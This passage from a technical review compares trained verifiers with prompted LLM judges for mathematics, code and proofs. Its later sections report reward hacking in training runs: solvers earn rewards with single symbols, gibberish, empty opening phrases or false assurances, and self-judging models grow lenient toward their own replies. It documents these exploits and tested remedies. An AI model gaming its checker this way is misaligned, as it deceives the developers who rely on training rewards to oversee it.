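| To solve mathematics, then coding problems (AceReason-Nemotron) | 72.9% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 73.9% |

Training the model to solve problems improved its judgement by nine points, while training it to judge made it slightly worse. Jiang and colleagues suspect that RM-R1's training data had too little code, since data for training judges often focuses on general human preferences. RM-R1's largest loss was on test cases, which such data would hardly cover. The result is therefore a reason to choose training data carefully, but it is little evidence about a verifier trained on programs with known test results.

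In a stricter test, a judge had to prefer a correct program to every wrong one sampled for the same problem. The 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 also beat its untrained counterpart here on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeding in 39.4% of cases against 26.5%. On programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet it did worse, with 51.0% against 57.7%. AceReason's lead shrank in this test, and it fell behind an untrained Qwen3 model of the same size. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to AceReason's preference for answers in a particular position, which does more harm when a judge has to get several comparisons right in a row.

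The order of the answers affected nearly all the judges, and for some, accuracy changed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Judges also did slightly better when they saw the whole response instead of just the program, and slightly worse when the code's comments were removed. A year later, *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of prompted judges for software, still described the approach as promising but fragile, with verdicts that depend on the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

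Trained checkers do better when the task is narrow. Another benchmark named *VerifyBench* (2025) compared specialised verifiers with general models in several subjects, varying the input they received and the output they were allowed to produce. The specialised verifiers were consistently more accurate, particularly on structured tasks, but the general models missed fewer correct answers and handled answers in unexpected forms better. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) found a similar division. Trained judges did better than GPT-4 on tests like their training data but had several weaknesses elsewhere, including a failure to follow general instructions. The paper concludes that they are not a general substitute for GPT-4.

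One further benchmark often comes up in this debate, although it answers a different question. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested ten trained judges in a benchmark called JETTS and compared them with reward models. Its leaderboard has no untrained judge, so it can't show whether training helped. It does show how useful the judges were to a model that was trying to improve its answers. When a judge picks from ten answers, its score is

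*h* = (*p*(judge) − *p*(greedy)) / (*p*(best) − *p*(greedy))

where *p*(judge) is the accuracy of the answers it picks, *p*(greedy) is the accuracy of the single answer the model gives at temperature zero, and *p*(best) is what a perfect judge would reach. If these are 65%, 60% and 80%, *h* is 0.25. A negative value means that the developer would have done better to keep the model's ordinary answer and skip the judge.

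Four of the ten judges scored below zero. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.177, compared with 0.113 for the best reward model. But a judge that compares answers in pairs needs 45 comparisons to rank ten answers, while a reward model needs only ten scores. When choosing among unfinished solutions one step at a time, the judges scored 0.138, compared with 0.195 for the best process verifier. None of the judges reliably improved results in coding. Revising an answer with a judge's written comments gave worse results than letting the judge pick from ten samples or keeping the first answer.

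Zhou and colleagues also found that an easy benchmark can hide differences between judges. On RewardBench, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter judge was only about four points behind the 70-billion-parameter one, but on JETTS it scored 0.039 while the larger judge scored 0.177. The two answers in a RewardBench pair come from different models, so a judge can use differences in style to choose between them. JETTS takes all the answers to a question from the same model, which removes most of these clues.

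### How much a better prompt can do

How a trained checker compares with a prompted judge depends on the judge's prompt. Naik and colleagues examined the effect of prompting in April 2026, using six models without training them. Two were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other four were smaller open models, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (35 and 122 billion). The models judged olympiad proofs written by language models, taken from three collections that human experts had graded. In the two collections marked from 0 to 7, a proof counted as correct only if it had full marks. The judges saw no reference solutions.

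Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort. The smallest models were about ten points behind the frontier models in balanced accuracy, but up to 25 points behind in repeatability.

The choice of prompt made a larger difference than the choice of model. When told to check the proof strictly, step by step, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort lost 27.3 points of balanced accuracy because it rejected many valid proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step can miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem in one line. Mahdavi and colleagues' model had done much better with a strict prompt, so a prompt that helps one judge may hurt another. The averages above also depend on the study's three prompts, and a different set might have changed the order of the models.

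The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Besides repeating a proof's bad reasoning, they sometimes noticed a gap, filled it with their own argument, and passed the proof as if it had been complete. A better prompt can make use of this habit by asking the model to repair the proof, then reject it if it needed any repairs.

Naik and colleagues had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts of this kind using 200 graded proofs, 140 of them flawed. GPT-5 Mini had described the error in each flawed proof using a correct proof and a marking scheme, and the researchers checked 15 of these descriptions. The search produced 12 prompts. For nearly every flawed proof, at least one of the prompts led GPT-OSS-120B to identify the error correctly.

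The number of errors that all 12 prompts missed is 3 in the description of the experiment and 5 in the introduction. The first figure is probably right, since it comes with the total of 140 and the details of the count, but nothing else in the paper confirms it. The difference is small, 98% of the errors found or 96%. It matters more that the agent had refined the prompts on these same proofs, and that an error counted as found if any one of the 12 prompts caught it. The strictest prompt found only 108 of the 140 errors by itself, and some prompts rejected up to 37% of valid proofs.

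The agent therefore searched again for a combination that would also accept valid proofs. It tried 30 rounds of changes on the same 200 proofs, and the researchers chose the combination that did best on another 400. This combination makes 12 calls, running one general grading prompt five times and seven specialised prompts once each. One of the specialised prompts checks whether each theorem's conditions hold, and another compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked. A proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

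On ProofBench, one of the three collections, this ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its repeatability from 76.8% to 92.0%. The accuracy gain is 9.7 points, but Naik and colleagues elsewhere give 9.1 as the largest gain, perhaps because they averaged that figure over collections. The comparison is fairer than most because it used the best of the original three prompts for the base model. ProofBench is also a better test than the collection that supplied the 200 proofs for the search.

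Twelve calls use more compute than one, so some of the gain could have come from repetition. Naik and colleagues checked this by running the best single prompt 12 times and choosing the most favourable voting threshold afterwards. The varied prompts were still more accurate and repeatable. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as the original prompt. The benefit apparently comes from separate attempts that look for different faults.

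The ensemble left some gaps with the frontier models. On IMO-GradingBench, the collection used for the search, GPT-OSS-120B with the ensemble accepted 14% of flawed proofs, while GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted 5%. That difference would matter to a developer who mainly needs to reject flawed proofs, even if balanced accuracy were similar.

The method that Naik and colleagues present as needing no additional training leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it used 600 labelled proofs and error descriptions written with a correct proof for reference. This is much like the material used to train a verifier. ThinkPRM, for comparison, was trained on 1,000 rationales. A better experiment would start from one model and use the same labelled proofs for both a prompt search and a training run. None of the comparisons in the table above does this, so some of the advantage of training may come just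 from having used the labels.

### What finer scores add without training

*LLM-as-a-Verifier*, from July 2026, improves a prompted judge by changing how its scores are calculated. Despite the name, its main results come from models with no training for the task. An ordinary judge writes a rating, and software reads the number. This method looks at the probabilities of all the ratings the model could have written and takes their average:

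score = Σ *p*(*v*) × value(*v*)

where *v* runs over the possible ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge would give one program a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, and another program a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1. If it simply writes the likelier rating, both programs get a 5. The averages are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second one wins. GenRM's use of the probability of "Yes" is the same idea with only two ratings.

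The full method uses 20 rating tokens, repeats each evaluation, and averages the results over several criteria. For programs, the criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether its output has the right form, and whether the logs contain errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared successful and failed attempts at tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which software agents work through a command line. Using 20 rating tokens instead of one raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%. Using 16 evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Averaging the three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. These gains overlap, so they can't be added together.

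An ordinary judge using the same model tied on 26.7% of pairs. Repeating the evaluation 16 times reduced ties to 5.5%, but the judge was then only about as accurate as a single evaluation with the finer scores. The finer scores therefore mainly save computation.

The finer scores can also replace ties with wrong choices. In one example, an agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. The better attempt compared the new query's output with the original's, while the worse one never compared them on the real database. Over 100 evaluations, the ordinary judge scored the better attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times. With 20 ratings, the finer scores were higher for the better attempt 77 times and for the worse one 23 times. This is an improvement if one attempt must be chosen, since breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56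 right choices. But the ordinary judge never scored the worse attempt higher, so someone who could send ties to a human reviewer might want to keep them.

The only direct comparison with trained models is in robotics, where the judge watches two videos and decides which robot got further with its task. RoboReward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes, chose correctly in 81.4% of cases. A prompted model with 35 billion parameters scored lower than RoboReward with ordinary ratings (70.8%) but higher with the full method, which uses finer ratings (87.4%).

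The same technique works on trained models. With eight evaluations, it reduced RoboReward's average error against human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72. The pairwise result therefore partly reflects a difference in how the scores were calculated. If RoboReward had also used the finer scores in that comparison, the gap might have been smaller or reversed.

### Judging one's own answers

A fair comparison should also control for which model wrote the answers. GenRM's prompted judge was at a disadvantage because it graded its own solutions. In JudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% on pairs written by GPT-4o and 44.8% on its own. Part of that drop comes from how Tan and colleagues chose the pairs. They kept only questions that the writing model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, so the questions were hard for that model by design.

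*TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland et al., August 2026) found a more practical use for this weakness. The benchmark has 300 statements from recent papers in theoretical computer science, each with the definitions and earlier results needed to prove it. A system called Colosseum explores several strategies for each proof, splits the problem into parts and revises the result. It solved 162 of the 300 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 165 with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

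The researchers then had the second model write eight critiques of the first model's proof. They submitted that proof if the second model judged it correct in more than half of the critiques, and otherwise submitted the second model's own proof. This solved 213 problems, or 71%. Always choosing correctly between the two proofs would have solved 217. It follows from these totals that exactly one of the two proofs was correct for 107 problems, and that the critiques led to the right choice in 103 of them. Almost any voting threshold gave similar results, between 68.3% and 71.0%.

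The critiques separated correct proofs from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.854 and 0.896 when another model had written the proofs. The evidence about a model's own proofs is less direct. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time. Repeating the check therefore adds almost no information, but unanimous verdicts would not be a problem if the accepted proofs were all correct. Paparas and colleagues call a model a poor judge of its own proof, but they don't report what share of these accepted proofs were wrong. Colosseum also revises a proof before submitting it, so it may already have removed the faults that the same model could detect.

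All of these results depend on a separate automated grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash, which sees the published proof, checks each answer four times and accepts it if at least three verdicts are favourable. The grader's prompt came from an automatic search on 100 expert-labelled proofs. The reported accuracy of more than 90% seems to refer to those same 100 proofs, although the introduction describes them as held out. Gemini models also produced the proofs, the critiques and the grades, and may share some blind spots. An expert review of the 103 cases would be a useful check.

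The easiest improvement for a developer to make is to have a model other than the solver do the judging. This requires no training and may recover some of what a trained verifier would gain from studying one solver's mistakes. The fair baseline for a trained verifier is therefore a prompted judge that differs from the solver, since beating a model that judges its own work doesn't show that the verifier beats the best prompted alternative.

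### Reasons to train and reasons to prompt

A trained checker may cost much less to run than a prompted judge, even if it is no more accurate. Suppose training costs $5,500, roughly the price of the cheaper 14-billion-parameter verifier in *Aletheia*, and each check then costs 1 cent instead of 6 cents with a large prompted model (the per-check prices are invented). Training would pay for itself after 110,000 checks, which would take about a day for a service the size of OpenAI's code reviewer and seven years for a team that checks 300 answers a week. Including the cost of collecting labels would raise the number of checks needed, while comparing against Naik and colleagues' prompted ensemble, which makes 12 calls per proof, would lower it.

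Training can also make scores more repeatable, at least for verifiers that write no rationale. They compute a probability from a fixed input, so the same answer gets practically the same score each time. Generative verifiers that sample their rationales are less repeatable, as are prompted judges, but Naik and colleagues' results show that varied prompts can recover much of the lost repeatability without training. A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, as Gemini's unanimous approval of its own proofs shows.

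A developer who trains an open model can also read its probabilities, set a threshold on labelled examples and rely on the model not to change afterwards. Commercial models don't always reveal their probabilities. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* includes a workaround, and OSVerify gets an adjustable score from repeated verdicts, so a prompted judge can have a threshold too. But if the provider replaces the model, the developer has to set the threshold again.

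The main advantage of prompting is that the same judge can check a proof, a program and a test case, and a developer can adapt it to a new task by rewriting a page of instructions. RM-R1, a trained judge, lost accuracy on tasks that differed from its training data, and *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* based its conclusion about trained judges on the same problem. Prompting also needs no training data. The best prompts in this section used labelled examples, 600 for Naik and colleagues and 100 for Paparas and colleagues, but a developer can start without any and add them later.

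Prompted judges also improve when new models come out. On CodeJudgeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.9%. Google's Flash models rose from 54.8% to 74.7% in one generation. A trained judge's accuracy stays the same until someone retrains it on a newer base model. The improvement in prompted judges isn't automatic, though. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test, so it would be unwise to switch models without repeating the evaluation.

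Work on either kind of checker can be reused with other models. Naik and colleagues tuned their prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, yet the ensemble improved all four open models. The labels used to train a verifier are just as reusable, but each new base model requires another training run.

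## Using a checker's scores to choose answers and to reward training

The same scores can help choose among finished solutions or serve as rewards in training. Suppose a solver attempts the problem of Tim's bill eight times. Four solutions overlook "each" and answer $42, three correctly answer $34, and one forgets the discount and answers $30. A checker then gives these scores, which are invented:

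| Answer | Scores | Votes | Total score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $42 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $34 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| $30 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Self-consistency doesn't use the scores and returns $42, the most common answer. Best-of-N returns $30, the answer from the highest-scoring solution. Weighted voting adds up the scores of the solutions that share an answer and returns $34, the answer with the highest total.

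If instead seven solutions answered $42 with a score of 0.2 each, and one answered $34 with a score of 0.95, only best-of-N would pick $34, because $42 would have more votes and a higher total score (1.4). Best-of-N can therefore select a correct answer that few solutions reach, but a single overrated solution can also make it select a wrong one. Both kinds of voting need short answers that software can compare, so neither works for proofs.

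### What the checks cost

GenRM by default averages over 32 rationales per solution. With 32 solutions to a problem, that makes 1,024 checks. The usual comparison nevertheless sets best-of-32 against self-consistency with 32 solutions, as if the checks were free. *When To Solve, When To Verify* instead gives both methods the same compute, with the cost of a problem defined as

*C* = *S* × (1 + λ*V*)

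where *S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. If checks and solutions are equally long, 32 solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 1,056 solutions. The study's trained verifiers could write twice as much as the solver, which makes it 2,080. Self-consistency stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so it would reach its best result for about a sixteenth of that cost.

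The study used the same model, or a fine-tuned version of it, to solve and to check. This table shows how many times as much compute best-of-N needed to match self-consistency, and then to reach a larger gain:

| Model | Checker | Test | Compute to match | Compute for the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Trained | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Trained | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
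| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Trained | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Prompted | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model | Prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The test sets were small, with 128 problems from MATH and 30 in each AIME competition, so the gains in the last two rows amount to about two problems and less than one problem, respectively. Checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, the trained Llama verifier raised the share solved by up to 30% relative to self-consistency.

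The fine-tuned Llama verifier needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that the same model needed with only a prompt to reach the same accuracy. Self-consistency, which picks the most common answer among many sampled solutions, was still a competitive alternative. A developer with a modest budget and problems with short answers should therefore try sampling more solutions before training a verifier.

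Above that budget, the developer has to divide the compute. Too few solutions may not include a correct one, and too few checks may fail to identify it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best numbers grew roughly as

*S* ∝ *C*^0.57 and *V* ∝ *C*^0.39

With ten times the budget, this means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each.

These results are for verifiers that write rationales. A discriminative verifier, or one that answers Yes or No without a rationale, only has to process each solution, so best-of-N takes little more compute than sampling the solutions. The study used the scores only for best-of-N. Weighted voting might have become worthwhile with less compute, since it also takes into account how many solutions reach each answer.

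### Steering a solution step by step

If a solver never reaches the right answer, no method of choosing among its finished solutions can help. Beam search uses a checker earlier, on unfinished solutions, and always keeps the highest-scoring ones. So if the checker overrates a wrong step, every remaining solution may soon contain it.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, reduce this risk by leaving more to chance. The solver proposes a next step, and the software accepts it with probability

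*w* = (*V* × *Q*)^α

Here *V* is a process verifier's estimate that the step is correct, and *Q* is a second model's estimate that a solution continuing from there will reach the right answer. To train the second model, the group sampled ten continuations from each unfinished solution and recorded how many succeeded. The exponent α sets how strongly the two estimates guide the solver.

The second estimate matters because a correct step can be useless. Suppose one proposal restates the problem, with *V* = 0.95 and *Q* = 0.3, and another makes progress, with *V* = 0.8 and *Q* = 0.7. At α = 1, the software accepts the first with probability 0.285 and the second with probability 0.56. At α = 5, it is about 29 times as likely to accept the second as the first.

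If the software rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with a higher *w*. This happened at about 46% of steps with α = 1, and at up to 71% with stronger guidance. The solver writes several solutions this way, and the most common final answer is chosen.

Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method had higher average accuracy than self-consistency, weighted voting and beam search on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. Their solvers also generated fewer tokens, but this count leaves out the computation used by the two checkers. In the main experiments, each checker had 7 billion parameters, while the solvers had between 1.5 and 4 billion. They also tried checkers with about 20 million parameters, which would take far less computation to run.

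### Why an accurate checker can fail as a reward

A fixed test measures a checker on answers that models ordinarily write, but during training the answers shift towards whatever the checker rewards. A checker might, for example, wrongly accept any reply that consists of a single bracket. If one test answer in 10,000 looks like that, the flaw lowers the checker's accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is too little for anyone to notice.

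Suppose a model in training is given a problem it can't solve. It writes eight replies, seven wrong solutions and one bracket, and only the bracket earns a reward of 1. By GRPO's formula, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the bracket's advantage is about 2.6 and each wrong solution's is about −0.38. The update makes the bracket more likely. This behavior can spread quickly because a bracket earns a reward on every problem, while a real solution earns one only on the problem it solves.

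Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed this in training runs. Their verifiers only had to compare an answer with a known one, which is easier than judging a solution without an answer key. Programs usually do this job, but they reject some correct answers written in unfamiliar forms, such as 45° when the key has π/4. One widely used program recognised only 78% of a strong solver's correct answers to a difficult set of problems. The group therefore had a program check every answer first and a model recheck only the ones it rejected.

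They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with several of these second checkers. They also tested how often each checker accepted meaningless or manipulative answers, using 471 answers of each kind. The last column shows the trained solver's average score on six mathematics tests at the best point of each run.

| Second checker | Accepted empty symbols | Accepted gibberish | Accepted false assurances | Exploited in training | Solver's average |
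|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | No | 55.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, prompted | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | No | 57.3% |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | Yes | 55.6% |
| General-verifier, fine-tuned | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | No | 57.0% |
| xVerify-3B, discriminative | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | No | |

Fine-tuning had improved the small R1 model by the usual measures. On answers that the program rejected, the model's precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recognised rose from 49% to 62%. To check the rewards, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned checker, the training reward rose sharply but GPT-4o's grades did not. The solver had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long string of nonsense. GPT-4o's grades then fell steeply and the training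 run collapsed.

The solver exploited the same checker on two more datasets. After training on one of them, a set of general science questions, it scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, down from 36.4% before training. With general-verifier as the checker instead, it scored 45.0%.

Only one of the three fine-tuned verifiers failed in training, so these results don't show that fine-tuning generally makes verifiers easier to exploit. The tests with meaningless answers didn't predict which one would fail. General-verifier accepted more gibberish than the verifier that failed. Fine-tuning had roughly halved how often the failed verifier accepted gibberish, yet gibberish was one of the two tricks that the solver later used against it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their solvers were too weak to find every flaw, so the checkers that didn't fail in training may still fail against a stronger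 solver.

The evidence for discriminative verifiers is better. xVerify resisted nearly all the manipulative answers, and during training its rewards never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. The solver also reached 21.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3% with the program alone. One explanation is that manipulative answers have less to influence when the verifier doesn't write out its reasoning. If so, the written rationales that help GenRM on unfamiliar problems also make a verifier easier to manipulate.

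### Replies that contain no answer

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind GenPRM, also found this problem through a training run, which they describe in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. The solver's replies had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening phrase announcing a solution. The judge, a prompted Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters, was giving these replies full reward even though its input included the correct answer.

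The group then tried ten empty replies on many judges, including punctuation marks and short openings in several languages. On a set of questions from many subjects, the average rates of false acceptance were:

| Judge | Kind | Empty replies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Prompted | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Prompted | 51.4% |
| Omni-Judge | Trained | 19.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 10.4% |
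| General-verifier | Trained | 4.6% |
| o1 | Prompted reasoning model | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompted | 0.7% |

Trained verifiers mostly did better than prompted open models, but they could also be fooled. On MATH, general-verifier accepted a single blank space as correct 66.8% of the time. The strongest prompted models rarely accepted such replies on MATH, though o1 accepted one of them 10.8% of the time on another dataset. Asking a judge to reason first or taking a majority vote over several verdicts did not reliably help, and sometimes increased the errors.

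To fix this, the group changed the training data. They started with 160,000 labelled examples that others had used to train a verifier. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence, which typically only restates the problem, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples.

Both new verifiers rejected nearly all the empty replies, even though none of those replies had appeared in the added data. The larger one still accepted a lone comma about 5% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller one agreed with human graders as well as before on ordinary answers, so it had not simply become stricter. This is an easy fix for one kind of empty reply, but a solver will keep producing other kinds during training.

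The two studies report different results for prompted judges. The Qwen2.5 model that accepted half of the empty replies in Zhao and colleagues' study accepted at most 1.3% of the answers in Huang and colleagues' main categories. The prompts may explain much of this difference. Huang and colleagues told their untrained judges to reject nonsense and showed them only the two answers to compare, without the question. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question makes judges much harder to fool.

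The fine-tuned verifiers in the other study were given the question, and their prompt contained no warning about nonsense, so part of the fine-tuned R1 model's weakness may come from its prompt. Testing both versions with the same prompt would settle this, and developers would do well to run that test before attributing the weakness to training.

All these checkers had an answer key. Without one, a judge can't compare the reply with a known answer, and the solver may learn subtler tricks. ScalePRM's solver, for example, learned to append an unrelated extra problem to its work.

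### One model as solver and checker

Using one model to both answer and check avoids the need for a second, and may be the only option when no stronger judge is available. But the model then supplies its own rewards. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied the problems this causes, using requests with several requirements instead of mathematics or code. A request might ask for a reply that mentions Paris, avoids the word "travel" and has three bullet points. The checker judges each requirement separately, and a reply that meets two of the three can earn partial credit.

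With a separate checker, the solver can raise its reward only by changing its replies. When the same weights both solve and check, an update can also raise the reward by making the checker more lenient, and the ordinary training objective does not distinguish between the two. The model also tends to overrate the kind of reply it produces most easily, much as Gemini approved almost all of its own proofs. The checker therefore grows more lenient until it outputs Yes for nearly every reply. In a run without safeguards, the share of test requests that the model followed correctly fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

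To steady the training, Dash and colleagues took several verdicts on each requirement, which makes the reward less noisy. They also kept training the model as a checker, partly on examples with known labels and partly on its own recent replies. They labelled a recent reply as meeting a requirement if at least 75% of the verdicts were Yes, and as failing it if at most 37.5% were. They left out anything in between.

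Finally, they added a penalty for Yes verdicts on replies that had failed at least one requirement. The full objective was

*J* = *J*(solve) + λ₁ × *J*(check) − λ₂ × *J*(Yes)

where *J*(Yes) is the penalty term, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the two additions. The penalty can also discourage correct verdicts, because a reply that fails one requirement may meet the others. This is probably why a small weight worked better. The results after 100 steps were:

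| Safeguards | Requests followed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Known labels, three verdicts, penalty weight 0.5 | 74.8% |
| Known labels, three verdicts, penalty weight 0.1 | 75.6% |
| With the model's own recent replies added | 76.3% |
| With eight verdicts instead of three | 77.0% |

The full set of safeguards prevented the collapse over these 100 steps, but the gain was only three points. With GPT-OSS-20B as a separate checker, the same solver reached 82.4% after 200 steps. A developer who can run a stronger judge should probably use one. A frozen copy of the starting model can't drift, but with it as the checker, the solver stayed at 73.8%.

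In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, the model judges its own solutions, but an answer key decides whether each verdict is right. This avoids the drift because the model gets no reward for approving a wrong solution. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof writer had a similar safeguard, since a separate verifier graded both its proofs and its assessments of them.

The researchers took three Qwen2.5 models and trained three versions of each. One version learned to solve problems, another learned only to check its own solutions, and the third alternated between the two. The solving score is the average on six mathematics benchmarks, and the checking score is the accuracy of verdicts on another model's solutions.

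| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Solving, alternating | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training only to check solutions improved solving about as much as training to solve. The largest model also used about a quarter as many tokens per solution. The researchers think it had learned to notice its mistakes and stopped rechecking work that was already right. However, it solved 11.7% of the 2025 AIME problems, compared with 18.1% after training to solve, so some hard problems may need longer solutions. For code, *Critique-Coder* found that training a model only on judging made it slightly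 worse at writing programs.

The checking also became useful for choosing answers. When the smallest model combined its own verdicts with majority voting, its score on MATH rose from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same method lowered the score of the version trained only to solve problems, from 54.2% to 53.0%. Scores from a poor checker can therefore make results worse, even when they only adjust a vote.

Training the 3-billion-parameter model to solve problems made it nearly five points worse at checking. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a similar problem with checking reasoning steps. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, instructions and tool use together raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 56.0% to 81.2%, but severely degraded its ability to check steps. Practice with tools over several turns, by contrast, strengthened this ability.

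On CodeJudgeBench, though, training a model to solve problems had improved its judgement of finished programs by nine points. Judging a whole program and finding a wrong step are different skills, and rewarding correct final answers does little to train a model to find wrong steps. A developer who upgrades a solver that is also used as a process verifier should retest how well it checks steps.

### Warning signs and tested remedies

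Most of these failures are invisible in the reward itself, so a developer has to watch something the solver isn't trained on, such as a sample of answers graded by another model or by people. These are the main signs, with remedies that researchers have tried:

| Sign | Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice gets worse as the number of solutions grows | More training examples for the verifier | Shum and colleagues | Steady improvement up to about 25,000 examples |
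| The reward rises but an independent grader sees no improvement | A discriminative verifier | Huang and colleagues | Rewards stayed within 0.004 of the grader's |
| Replies shrink to a few words | Opening sentences labelled wrong in the verifier's training data | Zhao and colleagues | False acceptance of empty replies near zero |
| Solutions acquire unrelated problems | Restrictions on the format | Rahman and colleagues | The solver's average rose from 34.5% to 47.4% |
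| The model approves more of its own replies while its test score falls | Labelled examples, recent replies and a penalty on Yes verdicts | Dash and colleagues | A gain of three points in 100 steps |
| The solver improves but its checking gets worse | Training on verdicts marked by an answer key | *Learning to Self-Verify* | Checking of whole solutions rose by 5 to 17 points |
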